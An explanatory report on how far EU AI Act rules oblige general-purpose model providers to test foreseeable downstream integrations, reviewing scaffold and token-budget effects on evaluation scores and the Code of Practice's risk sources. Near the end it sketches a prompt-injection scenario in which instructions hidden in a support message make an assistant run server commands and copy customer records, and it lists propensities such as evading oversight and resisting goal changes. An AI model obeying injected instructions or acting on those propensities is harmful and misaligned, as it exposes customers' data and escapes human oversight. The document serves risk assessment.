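# How far general-purpose AI model providers must assess foreseeable downstream integrations

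## Models, the systems built on them, and who is responsible for what

A general-purpose AI model is a trained program that can do many kinds of work, such as writing, translating and programming, and developers can build other software around it. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most advanced models. Most people use these models through a product such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. A different company often builds that product, and what the model can do there depends partly on the data, software and permissions that company gives it. Since August 2025, European Union law has required makers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the models' large-scale risks. Companies, regulators and researchers disagree about how much of a model's later use its maker must foresee and test before release.

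### Model and system

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for models and for systems. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of tasks, and can be integrated "into a variety of downstream systems or applications". Suitability for other people's products is therefore part of the definition. A model is one part of an AI system, which Article 3(1) defines as a machine-based system with some autonomy that works out from its input how to produce outputs, such as text or decisions, that can affect its surroundings.

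The difference is easiest to see with a language model, which takes in text and produces text. Suppose a shopper asks a support assistant where a parcel is. The software around the model sends it the question and a list of *tools*, which are functions outside the model, such as a database search. The model produces a short request in a fixed format, naming the tool and the order number. The software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces an answer or another request. Developers call the software that runs this loop a *scaffold*. A scaffold may also store memory between steps and manage the order of the work. With enough of this support, the model can act as an agent, carrying out a long task with little human involvement.

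*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent as a system, not a model. When a company builds an agent on another company's model, both the agent and the model are therefore regulated, and each maker has its own duties. The paper also notes that the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises makers of general-purpose models, had published no guidance specifically about agents as of early 2026.

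An *affordance* is something a model's environment lets it do or access, such as a tool, extra computing power or a payment system, as distinct from what the model itself is able or inclined to do. *Elicitation* is the technical work of bringing out a model's full range of abilities during a test. A model may fail a task it could do with better prompts or a better scaffold, and evaluators call such a misleadingly low result *under-elicitation*.

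### Who builds and who uses

The *model provider*, or simply the provider, is the company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market. A *downstream provider* builds a system on that model and offers the system to others. A *deployer* uses an AI system in its own work. The Act covers makers of models and systems wherever they are based (Article 2, in the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

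An invented case shows how the roles fall out. A provider is about to release a new and very capable model, and three *integrations* of it (particular ways of building it into a system) will soon exist:

- Integration A is the provider's own coding agent. It reads a customer's code, writes changes, runs tests and commits the result.
- Integration B is a support assistant that one of the provider's customers, a software firm, builds and sells to online shops. It can search a shop's order database and issue refunds.
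- Integration C is an open-source framework written by an outsider with no connection to the provider. It runs fifty copies of the model together, which divide up a task and pass messages to one another.

In A, the provider built both the model and the system. In B, the software firm is the downstream provider and the shops are deployers. The roles are less clear in C, because the framework's developer offers software with no model in it, and whoever downloads that software and connects it to the model may be both builder and user.

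The trained model is the same in all three, but its affordances differ, and so does the provider's knowledge of them. The provider designed A and can test it exactly as customers will receive it. It may know only what its customer chooses to disclose about B, and may not have heard of C. Which of the three must the provider test before release?

### What the AI Act requires of the provider

The Act has separate *high-risk* and *systemic-risk* rules, whose names are easy to confuse. The high-risk rules apply to systems and depend mostly on the system's purpose, so a tool that screens job applicants is high-risk even if the model inside it is modest. The systemic-risk rules apply only to the most capable models. The duty to assess integrations arises under the systemic-risk rules.

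Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the line of businesses from the provider to the final user. Although the definition ties the risk to the model's capabilities, the harm will usually occur further down the chain, in systems that other people have built.

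Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The Commission can also designate models itself. Training compute is a property of the model alone, so a provider can work out whether it falls under these rules without knowing what customers will build.

Article 55(1) sets out the duties. Point (a) requires the provider to evaluate the model, using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to carry out and document adversarial testing, or deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Point (b) requires the provider to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". Those risks may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market, or its use, according to the wording reproduced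 in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*.

Much of the later argument depends on the difference between these two points. Point (a) concerns the model, so a provider could read it narrowly, test the model in a plain chat window, and leave B and C to the people who build them. Point (b) makes that reading hard to defend as an account of the whole duty. People use a model only through some system, so assessing the risks from use requires assumptions about those systems. But neither point mentions scaffolds or downstream systems, or gives a method for choosing among them.

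### The Code of Practice

The detail comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers whose models come under Article 55 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). It requires them to write a safety framework, identify and analyse systemic risks, decide whether those risks are acceptable, and send the AI Office a Model Report covering this work before release. They must also test the model with scaffolds and tools that match those people are likely to use with it.

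The Code is voluntary. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a technical standard written at the Commission's request) is available. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. A provider that does not sign remains bound by Article 55 and must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". Under the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, non-signatories are to report to the AI Office how they intend to comply. A provider that refuses to sign therefore avoids the Code's specific testing rules but must still determine which integrations to assess.

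Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It also showed that xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, had announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign, and Euronews (2025) quoted his complaint that the Code contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

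### When the duties began

The obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

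An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, days before enforcement began. It postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 where the system is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that this delay applies only to Chapter III of the Act, which covers high-risk systems. The dates for model providers' duties, which are in Chapter V, did not change.

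For at least sixteen months, the Commission can penalise a provider for assessing its model's systemic risks poorly, while a company that builds a high-risk system on that model does not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. The provider's assessment cannot replace the company's, because the two have different purposes. But for some integrations, the provider's may be the only risk assessment the Act currently requires.

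### One company in two roles

A company that makes both the model and the system has both sets of duties. For integration A, the provider must assess the model under Article 55 and meet whatever rules apply to the coding agent as a system. Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office alone supervises most systems built on a model from the same provider or corporate group (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Exceptions include systems for law enforcement and border management (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, 2026). For integration B, national authorities would normally supervise the assistant, while the AI Office supervises the model inside it.

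When different companies fill these roles, each has information the others lack. The Code's transparency chapter requires a provider to give downstream providers documentation about the model, normally within 14 days of a request, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). If the downstream system is high-risk, the amended Article 25, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also requires a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help that the model's supplier will give. The same paragraph of Article 25 does not require the builder to describe its system to the provider. For B, the provider therefore depends on its contract terms and its own enquiries, and for C it may not even have a contract.

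### A disputed line

Applying these duties requires being able to tell where the model ends and the system begins. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, doubt that current law makes this possible. They screened 896 academic papers, included 37, and gathered over 80 definitions from governments, standards bodies and other organisations. Definitions of "AI system" and related terms appeared 83 times, but definitions of "AI model" and related terms appeared only 43 times, and many of these merely described a model as part of a system. Most of the official definitions derive from a few sources, chiefly work by the OECD, and share its ambiguities. The AI Act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model".

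Their examples show what can depend on the line between model and system. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, over obscene material. It placed the fault with them, not with the maker of the underlying model, because components of the application had drawn out the behaviour. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the handling of personal data in training. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, although the data may have remained embedded in the model. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, argued that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database of faces. Sun and colleagues accept that differences in privacy law mainly drove the outcomes in that case. AlienChat is closest to the present question, but it concerned blame after the event, and a court can hold the builder of a system responsible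 for harm without deciding whether the model provider should have tested for it earlier.

Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that arranges them, and a system as the model plus further components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. On that definition, the scaffold in A, the database connection in B and the message-passing software in C are parts of systems. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new data, can change the parameters themselves, and the Commission's guidelines place a provider's duties on those who modify a model significantly.

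The proposal has no legal force, and it gives little support for leaving scaffolds and tools out of a provider's tests altogether. Parameters produce nothing until an interface feeds them an input and returns the output, so under this definition even the simplest test of a model is a test of a small system. A provider that tests only in a chat window has chosen one integration, and has to justify using those results to judge the risks of A, B and C.

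## How much scaffolds and tools change what a model can do

A model in a chat window can suggest a fix for a program, but it cannot run the program, read the error message and try again. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups measured the effect of such limits by keeping the model fixed and changing the software around it. Some saw scores change by more than 40 percentage points, while others saw almost no change when they replaced a plain scaffold with an elaborate commercial one. A provider deciding how many integrations to test needs to know when the surrounding software is likely to make a large difference and when it is not.

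### What the parts of a scaffold do

The simplest agent scaffold, known as ReAct, runs only the loop from the parcel example, one action at a time. Much of the loop's benefit comes from the chance to correct mistakes. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), for a total of 21,730 runs. They searched some of the logs for errors and recoveries. Agents that repaired a failed tool call or a missed instruction partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. This is a correlation, and it may arise because recovery is easier on easier tasks.

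Longer reasoning between actions is a less dependable gain. Kapoor and colleagues compared higher and lower reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. In 21 of them the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two fairly small models on competition mathematics. Their accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and then fell. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models process text.)

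Tools let a model act, but it can choose the wrong one, and tools can break. In roughly 40% of the failed runs that Kapoor and colleagues analysed, the agent encountered an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Giving a model more tools can also make it perform worse. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case from the software company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

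A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks the scaffold has to manage the model's memory by dropping or shortening the record of earlier steps. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used a common solution in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Once the record passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary, and the scaffold replaced the earlier steps with it. A run can then continue for millions of tokens, but any detail missing from the summary is lost. Written plans, another kind of memory, can also hinder the model. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, concluded only at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

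Retries help more when the model gets feedback on whether its answers are correct. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, allowed up to 999 submissions per run and counted the best one. This raised scores on five benchmarks by 6 to 17 points over the first submission alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, the gain was 25 points when the software marked each answer right or wrong and 9 points when it did not. Most users asking an expert question cannot supply that feedback, but a programmer who has tests for the code can, so counting the best submission is realistic only for some uses.

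Running copies of a model in parallel raises the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Ten attempts at 20% each would produce at least one success 89% of the time. In practice, attempts by the same model tend to fail on the same tasks, and somebody has to recognise the right answer. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), a study of ten models, identifies the difficulty of recognising the right answer as the main limit on parallel runs.

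Copies of a model can also divide the work among themselves, as in integration C. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's GPT-5.4 use up to one, three, six or nine helper agents on the same 39 tasks. It solved 92% to 97% of them, with no trend as the limit on helpers rose, although scores that high left little room for improvement.

### The elicitation gap

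Evaluators need a way to express how far a test falls short of what a model could have done. The *elicitation gap* at a token budget *b* is

gap(*b*) = success rate with the best known scaffold at *b* − success rate with the tested scaffold at *b*.

Both rates must be measured with the same model, tasks and budget, or the result mixes the effect of the scaffold with the effect of extra computation. The measured gap is a minimum because it reflects only the best scaffold known at the time. If someone publishes a better one after release, the gap grows even though the model has not changed.

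Suppose a provider decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can complete 30% of a set of difficult tasks. The provider tests the model in a plain loop, and it solves 20%. An outside group then runs the model on the same tasks with the same budget, but in a scaffold that handles errors better, and it solves 35%. The elicitation gap is 15 points, which is enough to put the model above the threshold.

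Either result supports a conclusion more firmly if it comes from more tasks. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals, a standard measure of uncertainty for a success rate, with one attempt per task.

| Number of tasks | Interval if the model solves 20% | Interval if the model solves 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10.5% to 34.8% | 22.1% to 50.5% |
| 100 | 13.3% to 28.9% | 26.4% to 44.7% |
| 400 | 16.4% to 24.2% | 30.5% to 39.8% |

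The interval around the provider's first result accounts for chance variation in tasks and attempts, but not for the choice of scaffold. With 100 tasks, the whole interval lies below 30%, which looks reassuring but is misleading. Using 400 tasks narrows the plain loop's interval without making it any less misleading, so the provider would become more confident in the wrong answer.

The outside group's 35% does not establish that the model is above the threshold, because its interval on 100 tasks starts at 26.4%. The gap between the two results is also uncertain. If the two runs are independent, its 95% interval extends from about 3 to 27 points, though comparing the scaffolds task by task would usually narrow it. What the provider should do now depends on the burden of proof. If it must show that the risk is below the threshold, it can no longer do so. If it needs safeguards only once someone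 has shown that the model is above the threshold, 100 tasks are too few to show that.

### Experiments with large differences

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested a gap of this kind in a pre-registered experiment, publishing the predictions before collecting data. GAIA is a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds: ReAct, one that separates planning, acting and reviewing, and one that writes a full plan before acting. There were 139 questions with three attempts each, and 5,907 runs finished.

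On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the scaffold with a reviewer. GPT-5.5's score changed by only 4 to 6 points. Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results on the harder questions contradicted this.

The 28-point gap excludes runs that hit a fault in Anthropic's interface. If those runs are counted as failures, the gap is 14 points. The ReAct version also had different tools, with a full web browser in place of a search tool and no text editor, so the comparison mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. This mixing matters less for a provider than for a theory of scaffolds, because real integrations differ in both the loop and the tools at once.

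A larger gap appeared on CORE-Bench v1.1, whose 39 tasks require an agent to rerun the code behind a published study and answer questions about the results. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks (95% interval 83.1% to 98.6%) in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding scaffold, but 51.3% (36.2% to 66.1%) in CORE-Agent, the scaffold built for the original benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 did best in CORE-Agent, where it solved every task. It solved 92.3% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 82.1% in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, though its reasoning settings were not the same in all three. A tester who used only CORE-Agent would therefore have badly underestimated GPT-5.4 but not Claude Opus 4.6.

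This may be because, according to the logs, GPT-5.4 took its answer from an image of a plotted figure in 56% of runs in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. Agents that gave up on the original code and read figures instead were right only about half the time. Across all the models, 95% of runs that fixed the specific fault in the code succeeded, compared with 68% of runs that rewrote the code from scratch.

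Scaffolds also affect scores on coding benchmarks. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that switching scaffolds changes results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. Epoch AI later upgraded its own scaffold, test environments and token limits together, and its changelog for *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly for the models it retested. In biology, *SpatialBench* (2025) reports a rise from 33.3% to 65.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 on one kind of data analysis, with the largest gains on tasks that took many steps.

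### A gap that came from the grader

Some reported gaps between scaffolds are measurement errors. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points lower across nine models than one written for an airline customer-service benchmark. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the difference to the grading software. The benchmark scored only conversations that had formally ended, and the general-purpose scaffold often closed its conversations in a way that didn't count, so the software graded only 51% of that scaffold's runs and stored the rest as failures. When Liu graded the remaining runs under the benchmark's own rule, the scaffold's success rate rose from 30% to 43% and the two scaffolds tied.

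The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced the error and added a warning, but as of early November 2026 they had not changed the archived numbers. Liu's correction concerns the airline benchmark and does not remove the gaps that the same leaderboard shows on a small coding benchmark. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that the general-purpose scaffold trailed a specialised one there by 34 points for both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The correction is still a reason to read the logs before concluding that a scaffold made a model weaker, because the score alone does not show whether the cause was a grading fault or under-elicitation.

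### Experiments with small differences

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether its simple scaffolds understated what models could do. It measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which copies of the model propose and rate possible actions. Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised Claude Code and Codex for their own models, so these scaffolds might be expected to perform clearly better.

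METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code over ReAct or for Codex over Triframe. When it resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the preliminary estimate. The comparison covers only two models, and METR described its versions of the commercial scaffolds as rough around the edges. People also mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while METR's tasks had the agent work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

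*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample, running three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks, for a total of 5,778 runs. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, offers a single tool for typing commands. The other two add tools for reading, searching and editing files. GLM-5.3's score varied by 0.9 points between its best and worst scaffolds, and Kimi K3's by 1.7. The score of the weakest model, Inkling, varied by 7.5 points, and it was lowest in one of the two scaffolds with the added tools.

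The scaffold affected token use more than pass rates. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports the same pattern for two other models, tested with three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for a given model differed by no more than 8 points, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. This matters for risk assessment because a user with a fixed budget and a way to check results can use a cheaper scaffold to make more attempts.

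The gap in scores between scaffolds may be narrowing as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collected published scores on real software faults. GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%. The survey also found that a scaffold's complexity did not predict its success. But these scores come from different groups that tried different scaffolds, and scores have less room to vary as they approach 100%.

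That limited room for improvement probably explains part of the disagreement with Starace and with Nadgir and colleagues. Two of the three models in the SWE-Bench Pro V2 comparison solved at least 95% of tasks in every scaffold. The similarity of the scaffolds explains another part, because all three let the model type commands, and a capable model with a command line can do most of what the extra tools offer. The large gaps arose where a scaffold led a model to work badly, as CORE-Agent did with GPT-5.4, or where the tools were fundamentally different. Both situations still occur with newer models, since GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 were leading models in the first half of 2026.

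### Larger budgets

A provider can also underestimate a model by stopping the run too early. McFadyen and colleagues kept the scaffold constant and raised the token budget for six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They compared the results with what each model would have scored at the budget evaluators typically use. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points on average. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath test had only 12 problems. On two software benchmarks and a medical one, exceeding the typical budget added 0.3 to 1.3 points.

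Token budgets still matter for software tasks. The gains there are small when evaluators already allow up to 7 million or even 16 million tokens, but AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts lower and reports gains of about 25% on the same kind of task between 1 million and 10 million tokens. It also reports a larger effect on security tasks. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the most capable models could complete tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours, with 80% reliability. With 50 million tokens, the estimate was about 14 hours. AISI says that its usual cap of 2.5 million tokens and its simple scaffold understate what models can do, but it keeps the cap so that it can compare models.

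In an earlier test on security tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points. If each doubling added 5 points, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (a 20-fold increase, or 4.3 doublings) would add about 22 points. That would be more than enough to raise the score in the worked case from 20% to above the provider's 30% threshold, with no change of scaffold. But each further gain of the same size takes twice as many tokens as the one before, so a provider cannot simply keep raising the budget until scores stop rising.

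Studies disagree on whether performance stops improving as agents use more tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All of them kept improving, but after a certain point each tenfold increase in tokens brought a smaller gain. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* found a plateau in longer runs. One likely reason for the difference is that this second study left out methods that compress the record of earlier steps, while McFadyen and colleagues relied on one. If so, the plateau was partly due to the scaffold rather than the model, and token budget and scaffold have to be tested together.

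### The compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced a common scale for comparing different enhancements, the *compute-equivalent gain*. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to improve performance as much as the enhancement does. For example, if a search tool raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and the model would need five times the training compute to reach 50% without the tool, the gain is 5. The paper surveyed published results on tools, prompting, scaffolds, methods of selecting answers, and further training on new data. Most of the enhancements had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20.

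Scaffolds expose a weakness in using training compute as a legal trigger. A model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations falls below the AI Act's presumption threshold of 10^25. If a scaffold improved its performance on some task as much as five times the training compute would, the model would perform that task like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, but the scaffold would not change the legal calculation.

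Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and their estimates concern models that are now old. Later work gives reasons not to apply their multipliers to newer models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examined improvements to training methods and found that the measured gain depends strongly on how much compute the model already uses and on the baseline. A factor of 5 for a small model may therefore be 2 or 20 for a large one.

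Gundlach, Brown and colleagues followed up the 2023 paper by studying scaffolds with data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, measuring the cost of running the model instead of training compute. In the strongest cases, switching from a general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. On GAIA, the switch helped some models and hurt others, so no single multiplier would describe its effect. Liu found that the leaderboard had counted some costs twice and others once, which could distort such a ratio by a factor of two but could not account for a hundredfold difference.

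Gundlach and colleagues also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in their data than models did, after allowing for price and benchmark. Dan and colleagues found nearly the reverse: the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation and the model 2.7%. The two results are hard to compare because Gundlach and colleagues analysed average scores on many benchmarks, with scaffolds of very different designs, while Dan and colleagues analysed single passes and failures on one benchmark. Most of the variation in Dan and colleagues' data comes from the tasks and from chance, so even a difference of several points explains very little of it.

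### What testing more scaffolds adds

The evidence supports testing a few different kinds of scaffold rather than many similar ones. A provider that has tested integration A in a working loop, with a command line and a large budget, may learn a great deal about the model's coding ability from a second coding scaffold, but probably little from a fourth. Starace points out that even one alternative shows whether a score is fragile, and it would have shown that GPT-5.4's 51% on CORE-Bench was. These coding tests don't provide evidence about integration B, because its refund tool and order database let the model do a different kind of task.

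There is a case for combining results across scaffolds, because scaffolds with similar scores often solve different tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. When Nadgir and colleagues counted a task as solved if any scaffold had solved it, both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 reached 100%. Someone determined to get a result can switch scaffolds after a failure, so for deliberate misuse the combined figure may be more accurate than the best single score. But the combined figure also tends to overstate what a model can do, because it takes the best result for each task after the fact, and some of the differences would appear even if one scaffold were run twice.

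Testing many scaffolds and reporting the best has the same problem. Suppose ten scaffolds each truly solve 25% of tasks. On a test of 100 tasks, with independent results, the highest of the ten scores would average about 32%, which is above the 30% threshold by luck alone. Real scaffolds tend to fail on the same tasks, so the bias would be smaller, but it grows with every scaffold added. Epoch AI also warns that adapting the scaffold to each model risks tuning it to the test. A provider can address both problems by rerunning the winning scaffold on tasks that nobody used to choose it.

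Integration C remains the hardest to judge. Nadgir and colleagues tested at most nine helper agents, on tasks that a single agent could nearly always do alone. A provider can infer very little from their results about fifty copies working on a task that none could finish alone.

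## Tool access and other risk sources outside the model

If a scaffold can change a test score by more than 40 points, a provider that assesses only its trained model may badly misjudge the risk. But the Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to models, and most scaffolds and tools are part of systems that other companies build.

Recital (b) of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, is one of the introductory statements that explain the chapter's principles. In it, Signatories recognise that the chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". They also recognise that their assessment should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", factors outside the model: the system's architecture, other software that may incorporate the model, and the computing resources available at inference time (when the model is running).

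The recital's reason is that these things influence a model's effects, for example by making safety measures more or less effective. A filter that checks each answer for attack code might block a complete program in a chat window but miss the same program when a scaffold assembles it from twenty harmless-looking pieces.

The Code's tasks are in its numbered Measures, which begin "Signatories will", and not in its recitals. The AI Office would therefore find it hard to demand a particular test based on recital (b) alone. But under recital (i), Signatories must interpret every Measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, so a provider would find it equally hard to use the words "and not AI systems" to justify ignoring a model's surroundings.

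*Recital 110* of the AI Act lists a model's level of autonomy, "its access to tools" and its release strategy among the influences on systemic risk. Under *Recital 111*, the European Commission may also consider the tools a model can access when deciding whether to designate it as posing systemic risk.

### Three families of risk source

Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists *systemic risk sources*, factors that alone or in combination might give rise to systemic risk. The list has 37 entries in three families. It is not exhaustive, so providers may have to add others.

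Fourteen entries are capabilities, things a model can do, such as attacking computer systems, planning over long periods and evading human oversight. Ten are propensities, things it tends to do, such as inventing facts, resisting changes to its goals and colluding with other AI systems. The remaining thirteen, in Appendix 1.3.3, are "model affordances and other systemic risk sources". Most factors outside the model enter the assessment through this third group.

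Sorting the thirteen risk sources by who controls them makes it easier to see what a provider can know and change, though the Code does not sort them this way.

| Who mostly decides | Entries in Appendix 1.3.3 |
|---|---|
| The provider | Release and distribution strategy; vulnerability to removal of guardrails; vulnerability to theft or leaks; weak infrastructure security; lack of explainability or transparency |
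| Integrators and users | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems; scalability; level of human oversight; interactions with other AI models or systems; inappropriate use |
| No single company | Number of business users and end-users; offence-defence balance; vulnerability of the environment the model may affect |

The *offence-defence balance* is the relative advantage of attackers and defenders, including how many people want to misuse a model and how capable they are. The number of users depends on the market, although a provider influences it through price and access. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has proposed a way to measure the number of users, which it calls "reach", to help decide which models pose systemic risk.

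Some entries belong in different rows depending on the circumstances. For its own coding agent, integration A, the provider decides which tools the model gets and when a person must approve an action. It can limit scalability for every customer by capping the number of requests. If it publishes the model's parameters for download, it gives up most of its influence over the entries in the second row. For integrations B and C, the provider most often lacks information about the entries in that row.

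### Being able to use a tool and having one

The Code classifies the ability to use tools or control physical systems as a capability, and access to those tools or systems as an affordance.

More precise terms come from Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. A system's *absolute capabilities* are everything it could do with any possible set of affordances. Its *contextual capabilities* are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. A system that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection has the absolute capability without the contextual one. Its *reachable capabilities* also include what it could do with affordances it could obtain from its present position. For example, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers may be able to do so by browsing to an online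 calculator. Each set contains the one before it:

contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute

Giving a system another tool enlarges the first two sets and leaves the third unchanged, so a provider that tests without the tool may learn too little about the first two. The reachable set is especially hard to determine from a customer's description. For example, if a customer gives a model a command line, and a file on the same server contains the password to a payment service, the model can reach more than the customer meant to provide.

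A model's access to a tool can also be partial. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) separates affordances from *permissions*, the actions a system has authority to take. An AI system might be able to open and read a social media site without having permission to post. The Code's list has no entry for permissions. A model that can only read a database poses different risks from one that can also alter it, so a provider that records only "database access" omits important information about risk.

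*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, divides the terms differently. It defines capabilities as the actions a system can carry out with its tools, such as running code, which is close to what Sharkey and colleagues call contextual capabilities. It classes tools and access controls as affordances. A downstream provider using this framework might report that its agent has gained a capability when, in the Code's terms, the model has only gained an affordance.

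### Following one affordance through the assessment

Suppose the software firm behind integration B extends its support assistant, which can already search a shop's order database. The firm lets the model run commands on the server that holds the database, so that staff can ask it for sales reports, but doesn't change the model's parameters.

The provider's assessment begins with Measure 2.1, which requires it to identify the model's systemic risks in two ways. First, it lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and analyses their nature and their sources, such as the database and the command line. A data leak at one shop would be too small to count as a systemic risk, but an attack that worked in thousands of shops and that only a very capable model could carry out might qualify.

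Second, every Signatory must include four specified risks in its list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A provider must therefore list cyber offence even if it has not considered command-line access. For these four risks, tool access matters more at the next step.

Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios for each identified risk but sets no minimum number. In a cyber-offence scenario, a criminal could hide instructions in a message to a shop's customer support assistant. The assistant follows them, running commands on the server and copying the customer records. The criminal then sends the same message to every other shop that uses the assistant.

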